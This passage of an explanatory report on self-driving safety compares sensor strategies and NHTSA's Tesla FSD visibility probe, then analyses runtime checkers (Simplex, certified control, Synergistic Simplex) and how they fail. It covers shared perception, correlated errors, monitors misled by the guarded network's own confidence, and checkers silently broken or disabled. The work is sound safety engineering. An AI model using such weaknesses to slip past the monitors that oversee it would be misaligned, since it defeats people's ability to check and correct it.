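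The 200 million miles are good evidence that Waymo's combination of sensors works, but much weaker evidence that each kind of sensor is necessary. Waymo drove them with every kind on board, so there is no camera-only fleet to compare them with.

### Tesla's case

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, restated the company's position at a machine-learning conference on January 29, 2026. New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* reports that he called cameras the obvious solution. Blockchain News quotes him as calling self-driving "not a sensor problem" but "an AI problem". *Tesla emphasizes AI over sensors for autonomous driving future* (Krivonosov, 2026) summarises a later statement in which Elluswamy argued that the hard part is understanding a scene and predicting what other road users will do.

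The crash in Tempe supports this argument, because Uber's SUV had all three kinds of sensor and detected the woman, but its software misclassified her and predicted her path incorrectly. If most remaining crashes are like that one, a company should focus on improving its software. Tesla can also collect training examples from millions of customers' cars, but it could hardly do so on the same scale for a sensor that those cars lack.

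Tesla also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In a 2025 post on X, Elon Musk asked which sensor a car should trust when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, and argued that this ambiguity increases the risk. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had given technical examples in a 2021 conference talk, using recordings from Tesla's cars. In one, a car ahead braked hard, and the radar lost track of it and found it again six times in quick succession. In another, the Tesla approached a bridge over the road. The radar measured height poorly, so it reported the bridge as a stationary object. The software that combined radar and camera data matched this object to a car ahead that was slowing slightly, and the Tesla braked unnecessarily.

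Karpathy's examples, which involve an ordinary car radar of that period, show that a poor second sensor can add false alarms. According to *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (IT之家, 2026), Musk conceded in 2021 that a high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that none existed. Several such radars are now on sale. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) adds that Tesla later developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but abandoned it because the company thought it would add more noise than useful signal.

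Musk's question about which sensor to trust when they disagree is difficult. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, 31 percent of the objects were found by only one of the two detectors. But removing one sensor doesn't correct the other's errors, and it also removes the disagreements that could warn the car about them. It is better to decide in advance how the car should respond to each kind of disagreement, for example by slowing down when only the radar reports a large object in the lane.

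Removing radar didn't obviously end unnecessary braking either. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints of unexpected braking in Model 3s and Model Ys from 2021 and 2022, when Tesla was dropping radar. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in July 2026 because it found little demonstrated hazard. Some of the 2021 cars still had radar, so the case is weak evidence of whether removing it helped.

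Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's driver-assistance programme and is now chief product officer at General Motors, is a strong critic of the camera-only design. He argues that radar costs little, and that cameras can't see through thick fog or measure speed instantly as radar does. He also thinks that training cameras and lidar together makes the camera software improve faster, IT之家 reports. If so, even a company that wanted to sell cars without lidar could benefit from fitting it to some cars. GM has an interest in the argument, since it plans to sell a Cadillac with cameras, radar and lidar in 2028.

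### Knowing when the cameras can't see

A camera-only car can cope with fog by slowing down until it can stop within the distance it can see. Suppose fog limits the cameras to 50 m, the car takes half a second to react, and it brakes at 6 m/s². At 67 mph it needs about 90 m to stop. At 48 mph it needs just under 50 m, so it could still avoid a stationary obstacle. A radar that detected the obstacle at 150 m would let the car stay at 67 mph, but wouldn't make it safer than a camera-only car that recognised the fog and slowed down.

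The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software recognises poor visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. The findings in its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) cover nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the fatal crash, a Tesla struck a pedestrian in Arizona on November 28, 2023.

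Tesla had developed software to detect poor visibility when it began dropping radar in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either didn't detect conditions that were impairing the cameras or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" method, which it claims eliminates the problem of glare. The network uses raw readings from the camera chip instead of a processed picture. These readings can preserve detail that processing would discard, but can't restore light that fog or dust has blocked.

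In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when its vision is poor and to warn the driver in time. NHTSA has not concluded that the lack of radar caused the crashes.

Tesla's files may contain some of the most relevant evidence. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of vision-only sensing. NHTSA hasn't published the document's contents, so the title is only suggestive. The agency also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It further asked whether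 changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility had caused FSD to miss more hazards.

Tesla had until August 12 to answer. On December 5, 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as unresolved. It also reported that an FSD version released in November adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather.

This kind of failure matters more in a Cybercab than in a car with a supervising driver, because Cybercab passengers have no pedals to take over with. Tesla currently reduces the exposure by limiting the service. On October 2, it extended Robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Waymo's lidar gives it extra coverage in cases like this.

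### Complementary and redundant sensors

Two sensors are complementary if each supplies something the other can't. For example, a camera can read signs, while a radar can measure speed directly. Two sensors are redundant if either can supply everything the car needs for a particular job. A practical test is to cover one sensor and see whether the car can still do the job safely.

Whether two sensors can back each other up depends on the task. A lidar and a camera can both detect a stopped truck, so either can back up the other for emergency braking. But only the camera can detect whether a traffic light is red or green. If the camera fails, the car can't get the colour from radar or lidar, and would need the light to transmit it by radio.

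Thirumalai claims that Waymo's sensors are both redundant and diverse. Dolgov gives an example of redundancy in practice. When a Waymo's wipers couldn't shake off a tree branch, the car used its other sensors to return to the depot. Driving to a depot is easier than carrying passengers across a city, but a car that can do it after losing a sensor doesn't have to stop in traffic.

A self-driving car can have several kinds of sensor and still lack redundancy. *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar* (Popa, 2026) describes a bill that would require driverless cars to have lidar as well as cameras. A car could meet that requirement with a single network that combines both inputs and works badly when either one fails. Legislators who want redundancy would do better to require the car to stop safely with any one kind of sensor disabled.

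### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* criticises designs in which cameras, radar and lidar each sense some elements of the scene and contribute to a single model of it. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Its production design combines the two systems, each of which builds its own model of the whole scene.

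This design has a clear advantage over a single network trained on all the sensors, because driving on cameras alone would quickly expose a weak camera system. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, also argues that the car can keep going safely if one system fails, whereas a car with low-level fusion has to stop immediately. The design may differ less from Waymo's than this suggests, because Dolgov says Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before fusion.

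Mobileye also claims that its design needs far less testing. It estimates that validating a fused system takes hundreds of millions of hours of driving data, while each separate channel needs only tens of thousands. The reduction comes from multiplying the two channels' failure rates. If each channel makes a dangerous error in 1 hour out of 10,000 and the errors are independent, both make one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

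If the errors have a phi of just 0.1, both channels err in the same hour about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as they would if the errors were independent. A test of 30,000 hours would probably not reveal the difference, because even at the higher rate it has a 74 percent chance of producing no joint errors. Confirming the lower rate by counting joint errors would take hundreds of millions of hours, the amount of testing Mobileye wants to avoid. Two separate tests can show how reliable each channel is, but multiplying their error rates is justified only with other evidence that the channels fail independently.

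There are several ways for the channels to fail together:

| What the channels may share | How both could fail |
|---|---|
| Weather | Heavy snow hides a pedestrian from the cameras and the lidar, while ice on the bumper weakens the radar. |
| Map | Road workers have moved a lane, and both channels use the old layout. |
| Labels | Annotators overlooked the same kind of object in both training sets. |
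| Rare objects | Neither network has learned from examples of an overturned trailer. |
| Planner | Both channels locate a car correctly, but the planner misjudges where it will go. |

Mobileye could remove some of these links, for example by having different people label the data for each channel. The links caused by weather and rare objects are harder to remove, because both channels are used on the same roads.

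Mobileye gives no measured rate of joint failure in *True Redundancy*. Three of its researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, set out a more careful version of the argument in a 2017 paper on a formal model of safe driving. They assume only that joint failures happen at most c times as often as they would if the parts failed independently, so c is a ceiling on the coincident-failure ratio. If c is small, testing the parts separately still saves a great deal of data.

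They expect a small c for physical reasons. In fog, for example, a camera may miss a real object while a lidar may report a "ghost" because its light reflects off droplets, so the channels wouldn't make the same mistake. That is plausible for some fog, but thicker fog can make the lidar miss the object too. The ratio of 1.5 from Cao and colleagues' detectors doesn't settle whether c is small, because those detectors missed objects far more often than a car's channels could be allowed to.

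Multiplication also applies to only one kind of error at a time. Braking whenever either channel detects an obstacle makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. The 2017 paper dealt with this by assuming three subsystems and a majority vote. With only two channels, designers still face Musk's question of which one to believe when they disagree.

### Crashes with many sensors

Cars with several kinds of sensor have still made mistakes since the Tempe crash. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo with the same software hit the same pickup. Waymo said the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

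In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 mph. Waymo traced the crash to software that underestimated the damage from hitting a pole, and to a map that lacked the hard edge of the road. The company fixed both problems. A year later, it recalled about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. It had lidar, radar and cameras. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the system had briefly detected her legs but had not classified or tracked her, and that it had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

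In most of these crashes, the sensors had supplied useful information and a later stage handled it badly, as we would expect if Elluswamy's argument is right. But these crashes are a biased sample for judging how much sensors help. If a lidar lets a car avoid a pedestrian in the dark, there is no crash to investigate, so the crashes that do happen will tend to be ones that extra sensors couldn't prevent.

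### Comparing fleets

The strongest published crash comparisons measure Waymo against human drivers. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on surface streets in the same areas. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The differences are large, but they reflect the whole service, including its software, maps, cautious driving and choice of streets, not only its sensors.

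Waymo's safety record is hard to compare with that of Tesla's driverless cars because Tesla's have driven so few miles. In August 2026, Carscoops put the totals at 220 million miles for Waymo and 380,000 for Tesla. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi that is 80 percent safer has 0.8. Over 380,000 miles, a car as safe as a human driver would have a 22 percent chance of no injury crashes, and the safer robotaxi would have a 74 percent chance. Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes over that distance, it would therefore be only modest evidence that they were safer than human drivers, and it couldn't show whether they were as safe as Waymo's.

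FSD has driven far more miles in customers' cars, but with human drivers who may or may not prevent a crash, so its records measure the driver and the software together. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led the company to under-report crashes in poor visibility. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, add that the federal crash records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily check whether glare or fog was involved.

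The main problem is that the two fleets differ in too many ways, and more miles wouldn't solve it. Only Waymo uses detailed maps, and the fleets' software, streets, speeds and hours also differ. If Tesla's cars had a low crash rate but didn't run after 11 pm, cameras might be enough for evening service in Austin but not at 3 am. If their crash rate were high, the cause might be the planner rather than the cameras. A fair comparison would at least match road type, speed, light and weather, and count the trips each company declined to offer because of the conditions.

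A modest benefit would be hard to detect even with perfectly matched fleets. If adding lidar reduced injury crashes from 0.88 to 0.8 per million miles, each fleet would have to drive about 2 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A comparison limited to dark roads or fog could need fewer miles, because any benefit should be larger there.

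Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 allows a closer comparison than the one between Tesla and Waymo, because Tesla had similar cars with and without radar on the same roads. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any performance comparisons between versions and for its tests in poor visibility from before and after the change. Tesla was also rewriting its software at the time, so even these records may not isolate the effect of the radar.

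For a cleaner test, a company whose cars carry lidar, radar and cameras could train one detector on all three and another on the cameras alone, run both on the same recorded drives, and count the hazards that only the first detected early enough for the car to stop. Waymo could draw these recordings from more than 200 million miles of driving.

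## How can a simple checker keep an unverified model safe?

More sensors give a car's software better information, but the software can still choose a dangerous action. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always choose a safe one, and test drives can't rule out rare mistakes. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills less often than human drivers do. Any change to the software weakens that evidence.

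An alternative is to pair the network with a component simple enough to verify. The network, called the doer, proposes an action, and the simple component, called the checker, determines whether the car may carry it out. Runtime assurance means monitoring an unverified controller during operation and replacing any output that would break a safety limit.

The doer can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A checker called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

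### Switching in time

Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has four parts. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, verified one stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the machine. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747.

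In each cycle, the capable controller proposes a command. The monitor allows it only if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while it still has time to act.

The monitor therefore needs a way to identify recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup can keep the machine out of danger indefinitely. A machine can be in an unrecoverable state before it crashes. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which no controller can stop in time.

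Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stopped truck. The backup brakes at 8 m/s², after a delay of 0.2 seconds while the brakes engage. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20 × 0.2 + 20² / 16 = 29 m

At this speed, the car is in a recoverable state if the truck is at least 29 m away. At 28 m, a collision is inevitable.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, waiting until the truck is exactly 29 m away would be too late. Between two checks, the unverified controller might accelerate at, say, 3 m/s². The car would cover 2 m, reach 20.3 m/s, and then need 29.8 m to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup once the truck is less than about 31.8 m away.

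The safety proof doesn't depend on how the capable controller behaves. The car starts in a recoverable state. In every cycle, either the proposed command leads to another recoverable state, or the backup acts and keeps the car in one. Developers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof.

The proof depends on the brakes, the sensors and the road. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 104 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a monitor that assumed a dry road would switch far too late.

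One formula describes the recoverable states for a car approaching a truck, but those for an aircraft among mountains are harder to describe. Auto GCAS instead simulates its recovery manoeuvre repeatedly over a terrain map and acts when the projected path comes too close to the ground. In general, such a simulation has to end in a state that engineers already know is safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling in clear air. Hobbs and colleagues note that the further ahead the simulation runs, the less accurate it becomes, because of noise and errors in the model.

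### Finding and checking

Checkers have to be small because proofs about software take a lot of work. One verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years, according to Jackson and colleagues.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Similarly, a self-driving car's planner has to compare many paths for speed, comfort and legality, while a checker receives one path and may only need to work out whether the car could stop before hitting anything on it.

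*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a checker for this task can leave out. The checker must detect which ground an obstacle occupies, but it doesn't have to identify the obstacle, so it can't mislabel one, as Uber's software did in Tempe. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. The checker can ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle, because a car that stops for the nearer one won't reach it. Only overestimates of distance need a strict limit, because they can cause a crash, while underestimates cause unnecessary braking.

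The checker's advantage shrinks for other questions. To check whether it is safe to pass a child standing at the kerb, a checker has to predict whether the child will step out, which is as hard for it as for the planner.

Even a simple check depends on detecting obstacles correctly. Jackson and colleagues object that Simplex normally duplicates only the controller, so both controllers rely on the same software to interpret the sensor data. In a self-driving car, that software is usually the part most likely to be wrong. If it misses a pedestrian, the planner proposes driving on and the checker approves the plan, because the pedestrian is missing from the input to both.

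Jackson and colleagues doubt that giving the checker its own perception can work well enough. They want a checker that is simple enough to verify, catches real dangers, and doesn't interfere with safe driving, and they argue that conventional designs can't meet all three requirements. Their main example is snow. A checker that brakes whenever a few laser pulses come back from nearby will brake for snowflakes. If it ignores small groups of reflections, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell the two apart is more complicated and harder to verify.

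### Perception Simplex

Bansal, Kim and colleagues give the checker its own perception through Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that has no neural network and whose limits they can calculate. The main driving software is Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu.

A rotating lidar sends out a stack of beams at fixed angles. In each vertical slice, Depth Clustering treats the lowest reflection as ground. It then calculates the slope of the line from each reflection to the next one up. The slope is about zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a truck. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the algorithm marks that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

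Suppose two beams hit an upright surface on flat ground. The slope is zero on the road, takes some value between the last road point and the first surface point, and is 90 degrees between the two surface points. Whatever the middle value is, the slope must change by at least 45 degrees in one of the two steps. That is far above the threshold, so the algorithm will detect the surface.

The spacing of the beams then determines the minimum height at which an obstacle is sure to be detected. Beams a third of a degree apart are about 29 cm apart at 50 m, so at least two of them hit any upright object taller than about 58 cm. Bansal and colleagues extend the calculation to sloping surfaces, hills, noisy readings and objects that only one beam hits. For the lidar in a research dataset released by Waymo, the minimum height was under half a metre out to 75 m.

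The guaranteed detection distance sets a speed limit. If D is that distance minus a safety margin, a is the car's deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated car approaching an obstacle 0.75 m tall, with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.7 m/s (40 mph). This implies that D is only about 21 m, although the lidar's range is 100 m. The simulated lidar has just 32 beams, with large gaps between them.

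The assumed delay seems too short, because the researchers' timings show that the checker could take almost 0.05 seconds. Using that figure only lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s (about 39 mph). The road surface matters more. If rain cut the deceleration to 4 m/s², the limit would be about 13 m/s (29 mph).

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 163 as missed. The researchers inspected each one and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. But the same objects appear in many frames, so this is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate obstacles would be.

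In another test, a simulated car drove towards a stopped vehicle that had been deleted from the main software's detections. At starting speeds below the limit, the car with the checker did as well as one that braked fully from the first moment. Above the limit, it crashed more often than the one that braked at once. Immediate full braking is the right comparison because a car that starts 10 m away at 15 m/s can't stop in time whatever its checker does.

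The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also requires the laser pulses to return to the sensor, which may not happen in fog or dust, or when they hit glass. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth.

Another gap is that the checker brakes only for obstacles the main software has not detected. If the main software has detected a deer, the checker leaves the response to that software, since hitting the deer may be better than hitting another car. The researchers list Tempe among the fatal crashes that motivated their design. But Uber's software had detected the woman, then mislabeled her and predicted the wrong path, so this checker would probably not have intervened.

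### Certified control

In a design by Jackson and colleagues, the main software has to send the checker a certificate with the proposed action and sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The checker has no perception software. It only tests whether the evidence is good enough, and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence is insufficient.

Their main example uses lidar. A reflection from 60 m away is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam for the first 60 m. To show that the lane ahead is clear, the main software selects a set of reflections, and the checker tests three things:

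- **Distance.** Every reflection comes from beyond the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread.** The reflections reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section.
- **Density.** The gaps between neighbouring reflections are no larger than a set limit.

If the largest gaps between beams are 20 cm wide and 30 cm high, any upright object both wider and taller than that would have blocked at least one beam. The certificate therefore rules out such an object within the stopping distance.

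The main software can use any method, including a neural network, to decide which reflections come from snow and leave them out of the certificate. If it wrongly leaves out the reflections from a fallen branch, the certificate has a gap where the branch is and fails the density test. The main software can't fill the gap with invented readings, because the lidar signs its data cryptographically.

The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way. When the researchers altered the main software to mistake the cables for snow, the checker rejected its certificates.

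The checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates has 2,162. Most of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, and the researchers wrote only 98 for this task. But a checker that filtered out snow itself would need similar code, and someone would have to verify all of it. The researchers proved by hand that the 32 lines meet the specification. They also used a theorem-proving program to check, for up to 100 points, that a valid certificate rules out an obstacle of the stated size.

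A certificate can't rule out a tall, thin pole that fits between the beams, and the checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The certificate also shows only that the lane is clear now. A pedestrian walking towards the lane leaves no hole in the certificate until she enters the lane. If a bug stops the main software from producing a valid certificate, the checker intervenes even if the road is empty.

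### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake hard for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the doer and the checker exchange information.

The checker can give the doer a second chance:

1. The main software proposes an action.
2. If the action passes the check, the car carries it out.
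3. If it fails, the checker sends back the limits it broke, such as the position of an obstacle, and the main software proposes another action.
4. If the new action passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the backup acts, usually by braking.

The researchers prove that the chosen action is always safe if three assumptions hold. First, the check must never approve an unsafe action. Second, the car must start in a state where the backup has a safe action available, and each such action must lead to another state where the backup has one. Third, the checker must operate in the conditions for which engineers verified it. Nearly all the difficulty lies in making these assumptions true. The proof itself takes only a few lines, because every chosen action has either passed the check or come from the backup.

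The algorithm sets no deadline for the second proposal. A car at 20 m/s covers 4 m in the 0.2 seconds that a new plan might take, so a real system would have to allow for that distance or start braking while it waits.

Information can also flow from the doer to the checker, which is more controversial. Safety standards keep unverified outputs out of a checker because their errors could disable it. Bansal and colleagues allow some of these outputs. They diagram which functions can pass faults to which others. The checker may use a learned function only if faults cannot spread between it and the function the checker guards, in either direction, whether directly or through other functions.

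A lane detector passes this test if neither it nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. Software that cleans up the images for the obstacle detector fails the test, because one fault there could blind both the detector and the checker. Anything that uses the obstacle detector's output also fails, because feeding that back to the checker would create a loop, which the theory doesn't cover.

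With lane information, the checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere. The car is still safe if the main software misses an obstacle, provided the lane information is correct.

If the lanes are wrong too, neither design guarantees safety, and the new one, whose checker uses the lanes, can be worse. Suppose a lane error alone causes a failure half the time, and a missed obstacle causes one 80 percent of the time when there is no checker. Suppose also that a lane error misleads a checker that uses the lanes half the time. When both errors occur, the system fails 90 percent of the time without a checker, 70 percent with a checker that uses the lanes and 50 percent with one that doesn't.

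The rule doesn't establish how often both errors occur together, which is the crucial question. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither feeds the other, even if both use the same camera. In their experiment, a single neural network, TransFuser++, detected both the lanes and the obstacles. Glare could easily make it miss a stopped car and misplace the lane at once. The checker's lidar would still detect the car, but the checker might place it in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

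The researchers tested this direction in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. Each design had ten runs in each situation:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | hit it every time | finished 10 of 10 runs |
| With Perception Simplex | stopped every time | finished 1 of 10 |
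| With a checker that uses lanes | stopped every time | finished 7 of 10 |

A gap as large as 7 versus 1 would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The runs that finished with the lane-aware checker averaged 15.1 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

TransFuser++ can't accept limits from a checker, so the researchers tested the second-chance algorithm in another simulator, nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. No system has run both directions together. The tests also assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors.

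### Nvidia and Waymo

Nvidia supplies the driving software for Mercedes-Benz's CLA. According to Nvidia's documents, the software runs two stacks in parallel. One is a neural network that turns sensor data into a driving plan, and the other is a classical stack made of separate, traceable modules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that an evaluator lets the network drive when it is confident the network can do so safely, and otherwise hands over to the classical stack.

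This resembles Simplex, but the backup is much more complicated than a rule to brake. A classical stack that can drive through a city normally uses neural networks to detect objects, so engineers can't verify it as they could 32 lines of code. The evaluator's task is also harder than comparing a distance with a formula. If the evaluator's confidence comes partly from the network's own estimates, a network that is wrong but assigns high confidence to its output will keep control.

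Waymo also rejects giving one network sole control. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The company's account of its AI lessons describes an independent validation layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against traffic laws and physical limits. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks one of these or risks a collision.

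But Waymo also calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Checks against physical limits can be simple, but judging collision risk requires perception and prediction, and a trained model can get those wrong in the same way as the driver.

Waymo's published descriptions suggest that the two are not fully independent. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) puts a single foundation model, a large network trained for many tasks, at the centre of the company's AI. According to a passage from Waymo's blog, which a forum user copied into *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, the part of this model that generates paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could produce a dangerous path and also make it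 look safe. The descriptions don't establish how much the layer relies on the signals, or whether it has any perception of its own.

The layer can still be useful if it shares some parts with the driver. A planner can choose badly even with correct information, and a checker with the same information can catch the mistake. But without a proof, the argument for the layer depends on how often it catches the mistakes this particular driver makes. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles. If the layer stops 99 percent of these paths, one gets through every 10 million miles. But if it stops 99 percent of the dangerous paths engineers invent for a test and only half of those the driver actually proposes, one gets through every 200,000 miles.

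The same doubt arises when one language model reviews another's work. It also matters for certification, because car-safety standards let engineers split a safety requirement between two components only if the components are sufficiently independent.

### The checkers in Tempe

Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off in the SUV that crashed in Tempe, was a good candidate for a checker. It had one narrow task and its own sensors, so errors in Uber's software couldn't affect it. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the system usually avoided hitting the woman.

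A checker that relied on Uber's perception would have done worse, because it would have had only the last 1.2 seconds to act. At 19 m/s, that left about 23 m. After a 0.2-second delay and braking at 7.5 m/s², the SUV would still have hit her at nearly 20 mph.

Engineers could solve the technical conflicts between the two companies' systems. According to the NTSB, Uber later moved its radars to a different frequency and kept Volvo's braking system active during automated driving.

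The human operator was the only checker while Volvo's braking was off. People are bad at watching for events that almost never happen, an effect called vigilance decrement. Jackson and colleagues cite this effect as a reason not to rely on handing control back to a driver.

### Checkers that have stopped working

Everyone in Uber's test programme could have known that Volvo's automatic braking was switched off. But a checker can also fail unnoticed, because from outside, a failed checker looks the same as a working one that has no reason to intervene.

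Suppose a checker breaks down on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. It will be broken about 0.05 percent of the time if the car tests it every 10 hours, but about 14 percent of the time if a mechanic tests it once a year, or every 3,000 hours.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend "heartbeats", regular signals that show a component is running, and tests of whether incoming data is plausible. Without the plausibility tests, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. A heartbeat doesn't show that a car's checker would detect a pedestrian. A better test is to feed the checker a recording of a pedestrian while the car is parked and see whether it issues a command to brake.

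A second checker added to watch the first can also fail, so it would need checking too. This is another reason to keep the monitor and the switch simple enough to verify.

### False alarms

Operators may switch off a working checker if it intervenes too often. If a car needs its checker once in 10,000 hours, and the checker raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, its operators will experience 100 false alarms for every real rescue, and they may never see a rescue.

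One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

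Auto GCAS also has an off switch and a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that the switch made pilots trust the system more. Passengers in a robotaxi can't turn the checker off, but the company can, or it can raise the threshold for intervening until the complaints stop. If the company records every intervention, as Auto GCAS does, engineers can at least check whether the alarms were false before they change anything.

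### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these designs for cars treat stopping as safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup might fly it in a circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft's backup might put it into an orbit that can't lead to a collision. Even a good recovery can be wrong at certain moments. For example, Auto GCAS must not activate during a landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, or during mid-air refuelling.

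A car that stops on a level crossing or in a fast lane is in danger too. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 did so while pulling over, which is normally a sensible response to a crash.

Hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. At 25 m/s (56 mph), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 39 m. If the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², that driver needs 77 m to stop and will hit the car unless the gap was at least 38 m. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of just over 6 m is enough. But the first car then needs 78 m to stop, so its checker has to detect the obstacle from twice as far away.

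Engineers could have the checker choose between hard and gentle braking based on the traffic behind. It would then need rear sensors, a model of how other drivers react, and a rule for what to do when both choices would lead to a collision. Each addition could prevent some crashes but would also make the checker harder to verify.

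## Do separately trained neural networks make different mistakes?

Many backups in self-driving cars, and some checkers, are neural networks. Two networks can fail on the same inputs even if separate teams trained them without communicating.

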